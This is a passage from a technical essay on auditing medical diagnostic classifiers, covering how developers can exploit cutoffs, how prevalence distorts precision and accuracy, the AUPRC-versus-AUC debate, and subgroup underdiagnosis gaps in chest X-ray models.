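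Graded scales, such as five levels of suspicion, cause the same difficulty. McCrary's method and that of Cattaneo and colleagues both assume continuous scores. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that a binomial test also works on discrete scores, but the assumption that a score near the cutoff is equally likely to fall on either side is harder to defend when each step covers a wide range of patients.

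Scores may also cluster near the cutoff when a language model states its confidence as a number, because round figures such as 80% or 90% may be overrepresented and developers tend to choose round cutoffs. The size of this effect may vary with the model and the prompt, so the evaluator should count how often each value occurs. A score taken from the probability the model assigns to an answer, as in *Single-Pass Decision Scores*, need not have this problem.

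Repeating the jump test at other points on the scale helps check for all three causes. If scores also cluster at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, where nothing depends on the score, the scale is the likely explanation. Tuning to a cutoff of 0.80 would produce a cluster only at 0.80.

Some patients really are borderline, such as those with very early disease. Their scores would usually form a smooth hump that spans the cutoff, which raises W without creating a jump.

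The way doctors confirm diagnoses can also create a jump at the cutoff among ill patients, even if nobody has altered the scores. Suppose a hospital biopsies only patients the system calls positive. Doctors then find cancers just above the cutoff but miss similar ones just below it, and the missed patients enter the data as healthy. Separate histograms for ill and healthy patients would each show a jump, although a histogram of all patients would be smooth. Tuning can leave the same pattern if it pushes ill patients' scores above the cutoff and healthy patients' scores below it, so the evaluator needs to know who received the confirmatory test.

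A system may exploit the cutoff even if its scores don't cluster near it. System B's scores have no pile or jump, and a check for clustering would also miss a shift of every score by the same amount. McCrary distinguishes complete control over a score from partial control, where chance still affects the result. Partial control usually leaves the density smooth, so a model that pushes scores roughly in the right direction could pass the test.

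### Finding out which cause is responsible

A second reading of cases near the cutoff can show whether they are hard to diagnose. Readers who know neither the score nor the original diagnosis should assess cases from both sides of the cutoff, mixed with cases from further away. If the cases near the cutoff are borderline, the readers should disagree about them more often. Near-perfect accuracy on patients whom experts could not tell apart would be suspicious, since memorised diagnoses could explain it. If the new readings find many missed cancers just below the cutoff, the original diagnoses are probably at fault, and the hospital may need to offer those patients the confirmatory test as well.

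Auditors can see which scores have changed by running an earlier version of the model on the same patients, ideally one from before the developer knew the cutoff. In the tuning example, only 290 of 10,000 scores differ, and all of them started within 0.1 of the cutoff and crossed it in the correct direction. Real tuning would leave a less regular pattern, but an unusual number of small shifts across the cutoff in the correct direction would still stand out. A genuine improvement should also change the ranking of patients far from the cutoff. If the earlier version has the same cluster, tuning between the two versions did not cause it.

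The evaluator can also calculate results at a cutoff that the developer did not know about. At 0.85, the tuned and untuned versions of System A both have a sensitivity of 74.2% and a specificity of 80.2%, so none of the tuned version's gain at 0.75 remains. For future versions, the evaluator could agree a cutoff with clinicians and keep it secret until the developer has submitted the scores. The developer might still guess the likely range, so the cutoff should not be an obvious one such as 0.5. A developer who does not know the cutoff can most reliably improve the results by ranking patients better across the whole range that clinicians might choose.

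## Precision-recall curves and results at different prevalences

Testing a diagnostic system on a group in which more people are ill can improve its published results, even if the developer doesn't change the scores or the cutoff. Precision, the share of positive calls that are correct, is especially sensitive to prevalence. An evaluator can calculate how much of a rise in precision comes from prevalence alone, and recalculate precision for the clinic that plans to use the system.

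### Precision from Bayes' formula

Suppose a share π of patients are ill, and a system has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f (1 minus specificity). True positives then make up sπ of all patients and false positives f(1 − π), so

precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

Bayes' formula gives the precision, which is the probability that a patient with a positive result has the condition. At a prevalence of 10%, System B produces true positives in 3.09% of patients and false positives in 2.05%, so its precision is 60%. The table shows the precision at other prevalences, with the scores and cutoffs unchanged.

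| System | Cutoff | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 77.3% | 27.5% | 3.3% |
| B | 2.0 | 93.1% | 60.1% | 12.0% |
| C | 2.0 | 95.6% | 70.9% | 18.2% |

The formula is simpler in odds. The odds of disease after a positive result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, s/f, which is 13.6 for System B. At 50% prevalence, a positive result raises the odds from 1:1 to 13.6:1, and at 1% it raises them from 1:99 to about 1:7.

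Developers often have a good reason to enrich a test set with more ill patients than a clinic would see. In a random sample of 1,000 people at 1% prevalence, only about ten are ill, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity well. A set of 500 ill and 500 healthy patients gives a much better estimate of sensitivity and a somewhat less certain estimate of specificity. But the precision measured on this set applies only to populations in which half the patients are ill, and few clinics see such a population.

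Comparing precision between test sets with different prevalences can therefore rank a worse system above a better one. System A has a precision of 77% on an enriched set, while System C, the better test, has 71% in a clinic where one patient in ten is ill. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* advises against comparing tests by their predictive values unless the populations have the same prevalence.

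If only 10% of the ovarian tumours in the ADNEX data had been malignant, instead of 48.5%, precision at the same cutoff would have been 23% instead of 71.6%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, because it often rises as disease becomes rarer. System B's accuracy is 64% at a prevalence of 50%, 91% at 10% and 97% at 1%. At 1% prevalence, calling everyone healthy would be 99% accurate.

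A developer who picks the cutoff that maximizes accuracy at 1% prevalence will miss almost every ill patient. For System B, that cutoff would be about 3.8. Among 10,000 patients, it would find only one of the 100 who are ill, yet its accuracy would be 99.0%.

### Building the precision-recall curve

The table gives the points of a precision-recall curve (precision against sensitivity) for the nine patients in the earlier ROC example, four of whom are ill. The last column shows precision recalculated for a clinic where 10% of patients are ill.

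| Cutoff | Ill patients found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision in this sample | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.71 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 22% |
| 0.64 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 17% |
| 0.43 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.38 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 57% | 16% |
| 0.22 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 12% |
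| 0.10 | 4 | 5 | 100% | 44% | 10% |

Unlike sensitivity, precision can rise or fall as the cutoff drops. It rises when the next patient to count as positive is ill and falls when that patient is healthy, unless it is already at 100% or zero. At the lowest cutoff everyone counts as positive, so precision equals the prevalence, which is 44% in the sample.

Prevalence is also the chance baseline for precision. If scores were random, the patients above any cutoff would on average include the same share of ill people as the whole group. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) reports that a random classifier's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 in a balanced dataset but only 0.09 when there are ten healthy cases for every diseased one. An area of 0.40 would be worse than chance in the first dataset and far better than chance in the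 second, so a plot is hard to interpret without its baseline.

Software often summarises the curve by average precision, the mean of the precision values at each ill patient's score. Here it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57)/4 = 0.83.

Joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines gives the wrong area under the curve. Suppose a yes/no product has the same operating point as System B at 10% prevalence. Its developer draws a straight line from there to the point where everyone tests positive, which has 100% sensitivity and 10% precision. Halfway along, the line shows 65% sensitivity and 35% precision.

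With only yes/no answers, the one way to reach that sensitivity is to change a random half of the "no" answers to "yes". Among 10,000 patients, this would find 346 more ill people but add about 4,400 false alarms, and precision would be 12%, not the 35% given by the line. The line is wrong because the number of positive calls, the denominator of precision, grows as sensitivity rises.

The correct method interpolates the counts and then calculates precision. Between points A and B, after adding x true positives to those at A,

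precision = (TP_A + x) / [TP_A + x + FP_A + x(FP_B − FP_A)/(TP_B − TP_A)].

Saito and Rehmsmeier print the range of x as TP_A to TP_B, but in this formula x must run from 0 to TP_B − TP_A. They also warn that some plotting software doesn't interpolate correctly.

To redraw the curve for another prevalence, the evaluator keeps the sensitivity and false-positive rate at each cutoff and recalculates precision with Bayes' formula, as in the last column of the table. In that column, precision stays at 100% for the two highest cutoffs only because none of the five healthy patients scored that high, which shows a weakness of the method.

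When disease is rare, small errors in the estimated false-positive rate cause large errors in estimated precision. Suppose an enriched test set has 100 healthy patients, and System B raises false alarms on two of them. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision could then be anywhere from 4% to 56%, even if sensitivity were known exactly. A developer who plans to sell a screening test needs many healthy patients in the test set as well as enough ill ones.

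### The dispute over which area to report

Researchers disagree about whether the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better summary than the AUC under class imbalance, when one group of patients greatly outnumbers the other.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for the precision-recall plot. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on its ROC curve, one classifier found 500 of the positives and raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data. At the same point in the imbalanced data, it raised 1,600 false alarms, and precision fell from about 76% to 24%. The two ROC curves were identical, so a reader who looked only at them could miss the drop in precision.

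They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUC of 0.8, one of which ranked far more true cases at the very top. The precision-recall plot showed which one was better in that part of the ranking, but the AUC did not.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar result in real data when they re-tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. One dataset had 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, at 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and the highest AUPRC, at 0.106. The chance baseline for AUPRC was 0.008. A biologist who can check only the top few candidates would probably do better with MiRFinder.

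In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply that none of this makes the AUC misleading. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%. Each classifier's average AUC and the ranking of the three stayed the same, but each one's AUPRC changed drastically. They see the ROC curve as a description of the classifier itself, and the precision-recall curve as a description of how it performs on one dataset.

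Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC covering false-positive rates up to 10% for evaluators who care about the top of the ranking. It didn't change with prevalence, and it separated two classifiers whose ROC curves crossed, one better at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. As with any partial AUC, the developer should have fixed the range in advance.

Richardson and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of prevalence from the AUPRC by subtracting the baseline, dividing by it, or rescaling the area so that chance was 0 and perfection 1. None of these corrections worked, and a single operating point shows why. As prevalence falls from 50% to 10% to 1%, System B's precision goes from 43 to 50 to 11 percentage points above the baseline, and from 1.9 to 6 to 12 times the baseline.

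McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that swapping two neighbouring patients ranked in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking. The AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top.

The nine patients above include two such pairs. Swapping the healthy patient at 0.71 with the ill one at 0.64 raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, and so does swapping the patients at 0.43 and 0.38. Average precision rises by 0.063 after the first swap but only 0.024 after the second. Whether a metric should reward the first swap more depends on how the clinic uses the scores, not on how rare the disease is.

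This emphasis on the top of the ranking can also favour groups in which disease is more common, because their members tend to score higher. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly, and kept whichever version had the best AUPRC. The AUC rose in the 5% group and fell in the 1% group. When they selected by AUC instead, it rose in both.

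The effect was milder on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their proof also requires perfectly calibrated scores in the low-prevalence group.

Of 424 papers found to claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. This shows that the claim spread without much checking, although the mathematics is the stronger reason to reject it.

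McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC when nobody knows how the model will be used, and also when missed cases are very harmful, as in cancer screening. The second recommendation is weaker because, by their own theorem, correcting a mistake among low-scoring patients, where the missed cancers would be, raises the AUC no more than correcting one elsewhere. Comparing specificity at a fixed high sensitivity addresses missed cases more directly. McDermott and colleagues prefer AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

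Van Calster and colleagues find no reason to call the AUC misleading, and object that AUPRC leaves out true negatives, which usually matter in medicine. For example, a patient correctly spared a biopsy has benefited from the test. ADNEX had an AUPRC of 0.89, against a chance baseline of 0.485, and an AUC of 0.91, against a chance baseline of 0.5. The closeness of the two values depends on the sample being almost balanced.

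Saito and Rehmsmeier make a good case for showing precision, since doctors need to know how often a positive result is correct, but their case doesn't extend to comparing AUPRCs from different datasets. This limit is critical in an audit of cutoff exploitation because, although moving the cutoff can't raise either area, discarding healthy patients at random will raise the AUPRC and leave the AUC the same on average. An evaluator should therefore compare AUPRCs only on the same patients, and use the AUC and matched operating points to judge whether the scores have improved. Precision at the intended prevalence then shows how often a positive result would be correct in the clinic.

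### Recalculating is not the same as measuring

Bayes' formula gives the right precision for a new clinic only if sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the original evaluation. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats both as stable "for all intents and purposes", while noting that they can vary with study design and population. Recalculating precision with the formula assumes this stability, so it cannot test it. Testing it requires measuring sensitivity and specificity at the same cutoff in groups with different prevalence.

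Whether sensitivity and specificity measured on an enriched test set apply in a clinic depends on how the set was enriched. If the developer took every ill patient from the clinic and a random sample of its healthy ones, both measures should match the clinic's, apart from chance variation. They may differ if the ill patients came from a cancer centre and the healthy ones were volunteers.

There is good evidence that a test's sensitivity and specificity often vary with prevalence. In 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of medical tests, estimated sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points from the lowest prevalence to the highest. The association with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23, and in all eight, specificity was lower where disease was more common. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

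In CT scanning for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%. A hospital with 25% prevalence would calculate a precision of 44% if it used the estimates for 82% prevalence, compared with 88% if it used the estimates for its own prevalence.

A much larger dataset, 6,909 studies from reviews published by the Cochrane Collaboration, also shows sensitivity rising with prevalence. The odds of detecting an ill patient were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest, while the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high. If sensitivity were 80% and specificity 90% in the lowest quarter, they would be about 85% and 81% in the highest. The studies cover many kinds of medical tests, and the size of the effect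 could be different for AI systems.

These changes probably occur because places where disease is common also see different patients, not because prevalence has a direct effect. Adding more patients of the same kind would not alter the share of them that a test detects. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with a trait that varies continuously, such as blood sugar, and a fixed level above which a person counts as diseased. When they lowered the population's average, fewer people had the disease, and a larger share of those who did were only just above that level, so sensitivity fell. Healthy people were further below it, so specificity rose. Both changed by about 30% over the range they simulated.

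Moving a system from a hospital to a screening programme can reduce false alarms and increase missed cases, just as raising its cutoff would. The evaluator can tell these apart by checking whether the cutoff changed and comparing how severe the disease was in each group. Doctors may also confirm disease differently in each setting, and an imperfect reference test distorts sensitivity and specificity by amounts that depend on prevalence.

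Sensitivity and specificity sometimes stay roughly constant as prevalence changes. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile infection* pooled studies of a laboratory test for a gut infection. Sensitivity was 99% and specificity 96% in studies where prevalence was below 15%, compared with 97% and 95% where it was above 15%. At 5% prevalence, the low-prevalence figures give a precision of 57% and the high-prevalence figures give 51%. Specificity in the low-prevalence group could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%, which would put precision between about 39% and 72%, so this uncertainty matters more than the difference between the groups.

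To test the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at different prevalences, the evaluator should use groups that differ naturally, such as screening patients and patients referred by a specialist. Randomly discarding healthy patients from one dataset wouldn't test it, because sensitivity and specificity would stay the same by construction. The low-prevalence group also has to be large. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 patients would include only about ten ill ones, and a sensitivity near 31% would have a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points either way.

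### A cutoff changed because of prevalence

In *Attention-Driven CNNs as a Strong Default for HER2 Prediction from DCE-MRI*, Fridman and Goldstein (2026) adjusted a cutoff for prevalence and openly explained why. They trained models to predict from breast MRI scans whether a tumour is positive for HER2, a receptor that determines which targeted drugs a patient can receive. About 24% of the 1,149 patients had HER2-positive tumours, but they trained on batches that were half positive to make training more stable. This made the scores too high for the real population, so they raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 and published results at both.

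| Best model, 132 test patients | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive tumours found (of 32) | 28 | 13 |
| False alarms (of 100) | 59 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| Precision | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Youden index | 0.285 | 0.266 |
| AUC | 0.744 | 0.744 |

Accuracy rose by 23 points with no change to the model's scores. Calling all 132 tumours negative would have been right in 100 cases, one more than the model got right at a cutoff of 0.7. Fridman and Goldstein gave the reason for the cutoff, chose it on validation patients, reported the loss of sensitivity and used the AUC as their main comparison. If they had published only the accuracy figures, this would look like cutoff exploitation.

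Bayes' formula provides a check on their reasoning. If the scores are accurate probabilities for a population that is half positive, the odds for a real patient are the score's odds multiplied by π/(1 − π), or about 0.32 here. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 24%, and a score of 0.7 means about 43%. Calling a tumour positive only when it is more likely than not to be positive would require a cutoff of 0.76. Raising the cutoff was therefore right, and 0.7 is a smaller increase than this rule would require.

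Prevalence alone can't justify a cutoff. It helps convert a score into a probability, but doctors still have to decide what probability is high enough to act on. A 43% cutoff implies that a missed HER2-positive tumour is only about a third worse than a false alarm. Fridman and Goldstein don't give a clinical reason for that weighting.

The paper reports that the best cutoff on the validation data was between 0.65 and 0.75 for every model, but doesn't say which measure was optimised. At 0.7, one of the rival models, a vision transformer, classified no test patient as positive. That cutoff could still be the best one if the measure was accuracy, since classifying every patient as negative is 75.8% accurate.

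The transformers' sharp drop in performance at a cutoff of 0.7 reflects the choice of cutoff more than the models' reliability, although Fridman and Goldstein take it as a sign that their own model is more reliable. At 0.5, the vision transformer found 18 of 32 positive tumours with 23 false alarms. Its Youden index of 0.332 was higher than their model's at either cutoff, although its AUC was lower, at 0.66.

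The team also tested the model at another hospital, on 43 lesions of which 37% were HER2-positive. With the same cutoff and image processing, sensitivity rose from 41% to 69% and specificity fell from 86% to 63%. Precision recalculated from the original sensitivity and specificity would be 63% at this prevalence, but measured precision was 52%, with 11 of 21 positive calls correct.

With so few positive calls, the gap in precision could be due to chance, but the fall in specificity is harder to explain that way. Higher prevalence usually shifts both measures in these directions, but the scanner and imaging protocol also differed, and the AUC fell to 0.61. The result shows that recalculation was unsafe here, but not why. The team's argument for 0.7 would also need to change, because at 37% prevalence the more-likely-than-not cutoff drops from 0.76 to about 0.63.

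### What to request from the developer

The evaluator should ask for results on the original test set, the same results recalculated for the intended prevalence, and results measured in the intended setting. The table shows hypothetical answers for System B, whose developer tested it on referred patients and wants to sell it for screening. In this example, the ill patients found by screening have milder disease, with a mean score of 1.2 instead of 1.5.

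The measured sensitivity of 21% has a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 27%, which excludes the 31% from the original test. The recalculated precision was therefore too high. The developer should supply such an interval for every measured figure, along with the dates and places of recruitment and the number of patients at each stage of disease.

| System B at a cutoff of 2.0 | Enriched test set | Recalculated for screening | Measured in screening |
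|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and healthy patients | 500 and 500 | none added | 200 and 19,800 |
| Prevalence | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 30.9% | 30.9% (assumed) | 21.2% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 97.7% (assumed) | 97.7% |
| Precision | 93.1% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Precision if everyone is called ill | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| False alarms per ill patient found | 0.07 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
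| Accuracy if everyone is called healthy | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| AUC | 0.856 | 0.856 (assumed) | 0.802 |

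## Results by patient subgroup at one fixed cutoff

A system can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss far more disease in one of them. Suppose the cutoff is 0.75 for everyone, one patient in ten is ill in each group, and System A scores every patient in the second group 0.5 lower than it would score a similar patient in the first. The AUC within the second group doesn't change, just as it didn't when the scanner lowered every score.

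| Patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.856 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Second group | 0.856 | 59.9% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.848 | 68.6% | 83.4% | 81.9% |

System A misses 40% of ill patients in the second group and 23% in the first. An evaluator who compared only the AUCs, which are equal, would miss this difference. One who compared accuracy would conclude that the system works better for the second group, because most patients are healthy and fewer healthy patients in that group reach the cutoff. The evaluator therefore needs each group's sensitivity and specificity at the locked cutoff, and the numbers of ill and healthy patients used to calculate them.

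### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for gaps of this kind in three public collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays. They trained a standard image classifier on each collection and on all three combined. The classifier could label an image "no finding", meaning that it detected no disease. They used a single cutoff for all groups, chosen to maximise F1, and measured the share of images showing disease that the classifier labelled "no finding". This share is 1 minus the sensitivity for disease of any kind.

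In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection studied that had data on race and insurance, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. The miss rate was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80.

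Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would raise both errors, so the model must be selectively underdiagnosing these patients. But the second group in the example shows the same pattern after only a uniform drop in scores. The pattern is evidence that the groups have different operating points, but it doesn't show why. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports the same pattern in a newer kind of model, with a gap of about 20 percentage points in missed disease between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

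Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in a published reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, that a single cutoff should be expected to give unequal results when groups differ in age and in how common disease is. In CheXpert, another of the three collections, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.

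They also object that the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. If doctors had overlooked disease more often in one group, a model that copied their mistakes would match the test labels and look fair, while a fair model would look biased because it disagreed with those labels.

The second possibility fits the results poorly. A fair model would detect disease in images that doctors had wrongly called clear, and each detection would count as a false alarm. The underdiagnosed groups would then have had more false alarms, but they had fewer. The results fit better with a model that had learned the doctors' mistakes, or with a difference in age or disease prevalence between the groups.

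Labelling errors can still badly distort the figures. About nine in ten CheXpert images show some disease. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images do, and 45 of those 900 are wrongly labelled clear. A system with a true sensitivity and specificity of 77.3% would flag about 57 of the 145 images labelled clear, so its false-positive rate would appear to be 40% instead of 23%.

### Matching the groups

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues, the same Imperial College London team, tested how much of the gap came from the make-up of the test sets. They trained models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and, for each model and task, set one cutoff that gave a 20% false-positive rate across all patients. They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease prevalence. The table uses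 figures from the 2023 journal version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, and restates the "no finding" results as missed disease and false alarms.

| Task and dataset | Patients | AUC | Disease missed | False alarms | Disease missed after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, CheXpert | White | 0.87 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| | Black | 0.88 | 23% | 16% | 20% |
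| Any disease, MIMIC-CXR | White | 0.85 | 19% | 25% | 20% |
| | Black | 0.85 | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | White | 0.86 | 23% | 21% | 22% |
| | Black | 0.86 | 29% | 16% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | White | 0.89 | 16% | 22% | 15% |
| | Black | 0.91 | 21% | 15% | 20% |

In all four comparisons, the AUC was at least as high for Black patients as for White patients, but the model missed disease in Black patients more often, by three to six percentage points.

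Matching almost closed the gap for disease of any kind. Changing only the number of ill patients wouldn't alter the share of them that a model misses, so the improvement must come from matching age or from a change in their mix of diseases. Age is a plausible cause, since Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others.

The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) hardly changed. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse at detecting it in Black patients. The matched AUCs support this in CheXpert, at 0.85 for Black and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.89, so the gap there looks like the result of a shifted operating point.

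The team also tested each model on the other dataset and found similar gaps, which suggests that the test sets matter more than the training data. But software extracted the labels in both datasets from radiology reports, so a shared labelling bias could also explain the similar gaps.

Matching patients across subgroups can explain a gap, but the clinic's patients aren't matched, so the gap still affects them. A young patient whose disease the model misses is no better off because the model misses disease in young people generally. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues similarly argue that a lower prevalence in one group doesn't excuse missing more of its disease. The cause of the gap does matter for choosing a remedy. Bernhardt and colleagues think that adjusting cutoffs or reweighting the training data can correct for differences in age and prevalence, but that experts must relabel the images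 if the labels are biased.

### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often patients labelled "no finding" were ill. This rate was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, even though in most of the datasets the model was more likely to miss disease in women than in men. This can happen because fewer patients were ill in the groups with lower rates.

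The same conflict affects positive results, because two groups with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate but different prevalence must differ in precision. At System A's operating point, precision is 27.5% in a group with 10% prevalence and 46.0% in one with 20%.

A developer could equalise precision by lowering the second group's cutoff until its precision fell to 27.5%. That group's false-positive rate would then be about 64%, compared with 23% in the first group.

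Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that only a perfect classifier can equalise all three measures. This is slightly too strong, because a system that has no false positives and misses the same share of ill patients in every group also equalises them, with 100% precision throughout. Few real systems come close to that, so almost any system will look unfair on some measure, and a developer can usually find another on which it looks fair. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results, based on what the clinic does with a positive call. If the system decides who sees a doctor first, the rate of missed disease is probably the one to equalise.

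### Severity and the mix of patients

Test sets usually record age and sex, but they may not record how advanced each patient's disease is. Suppose System A gives ill patients a mean score of 1.0 if their disease is mild and 2.0 if it is advanced. At a cutoff of 0.75, it detects 59.9% of the mild cases and 89.4% of the advanced ones. If 80% of ill women and 20% of ill men have mild disease, sensitivity is 66% for women and 84% for men, even though the system is equally likely to detect disease in a woman and a man whose disease is equally advanced.

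The type of disease can have the same effect. In the chest X-ray study, the patients whose disease the model missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. A group with many lung lesions would probably have a high miss rate for that reason alone.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose patients differ. They suggest reweighting the whole test set until it has the same mix of patients as the group in question, then subtracting the reweighted result from the group's actual result. To apply this to severity:

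1. Measure sensitivity for mild and advanced disease across all ill patients, which here gives 59.9% and 89.4%.
2. Weight these by the group's own mix. For women, 0.8 × 59.9% + 0.2 × 89.4% = 65.8%.
3. Compare this with the sensitivity measured in women. If that is also about 66%, severity explains the gap. If it is 55%, about 11 points remain unexplained.

A poor model can still show a difference of zero. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from cases that are unavoidably hard. In this example, a model that handles mild disease badly because its developer trained it on too few mild cases would pass and still miss more disease in women. Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on US census data, where the models predicted income and public insurance, so its value for diagnostic systems is still unproven.

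Developers can exploit the same arithmetic by testing on more patients with advanced disease. If half of the ill patients in System A's test set have mild disease, its sensitivity is 74.7%. If 80% have advanced disease, its sensitivity rises to 83.5% with the same scores and cutoff. A worse version of the system can even appear to be an improvement. If it found only 57% of mild and 87% of advanced cases, its sensitivity on the easier test set would be 81.0%, higher than the old version's 74.7% on the harder one.

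Recalculating both versions' sensitivity with the same mix of mild and advanced cases removes this advantage. At half of each, the new version's sensitivity is 72.0%. The mix should be the one the clinic expects. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) points out that test data should match the target population rather than be a random subset of the pool that supplied the training data.

### Separate cutoffs for separate groups

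In the first example, lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.25 would give both groups the same sensitivity and specificity. There is a good case for doing so, because the same score means a different risk in each group. At 10% prevalence, a patient who scores exactly 0.75 has a 10% chance of being ill in the first group and a 19% chance in the second. With one cutoff for everyone, patients in the second group need nearly twice the risk to count as positive. Blum and colleagues used similar reasoning when they set a separate cutoff for each mammography device, since the device itself shifted the scores.

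If a given score means the same risk in both groups, separate cutoffs are much harder to defend, because two patients with equal risks would get different calls because of their group. An evaluator can check this by comparing the share of patients who are ill in each group among those with similar scores, particularly near the cutoff.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several objections to separate cutoffs:

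- Small groups have too few patients to set a cutoff precisely.
- The number of groups grows quickly. Crossing sex, age band, race and insurance as they recorded them in MIMIC-CXR would give 180 groups.
- Race is partly a social category, and the same person may report it differently at different times.
- Cutoffs can equalise both error rates only where the groups' ROC curves meet.

The last objection applies if System A separates sick from healthy patients in the second group as well as System C does. With sensitivity set at 77.3%, false alarms would affect 10.6% of healthy patients in the second group and 22.7% in the first. Equalising both sensitivity and the false-positive rate would require adding random false alarms in the second group, which would help nobody. Equalising sensitivity alone is easy and may be enough if missed disease is the main concern, but the clinic would have to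 accept different false-positive rates and know which group each patient belongs to.

Even if there are good reasons to use a separate cutoff for each group, tuning those cutoffs on the test data is cutoff exploitation. In a PHQ-9 experiment, Levis and colleagues found that picking the best cutoff inflated sensitivity far more in samples of 100 people than in samples of 1,000. A developer who splits 1,000 test patients into ten groups of 100 and picks the best cutoff for each could therefore expect the larger inflation, even if the groups don't differ.

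Separate cutoffs can also raise overall accuracy by giving everyone in one group a negative result, including those who are ill. If 1% of a group are ill, System A's accuracy there is 77.3%, and a cutoff so high that nobody tests positive would raise it to 99%. The evaluator should ask when the developer set each group's cutoff and on which patients, and compare each group's results with its results at one common cutoff.

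### Small groups and many comparisons

A large gap between groups may come from very few patients. RISED, the set of pre-deployment checks described earlier, sets a limit of 0.05 on the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup AUC. On hospital readmission data, the gap was 0.262 (95% interval 0.110 to 0.346). Bellibatlu and colleagues don't give the sizes of the best and worst groups, so a reader can't judge how much chance contributed to it. The interval is also probably too narrow, because they resampled hospital stays instead of patients, and some patients had several stays.

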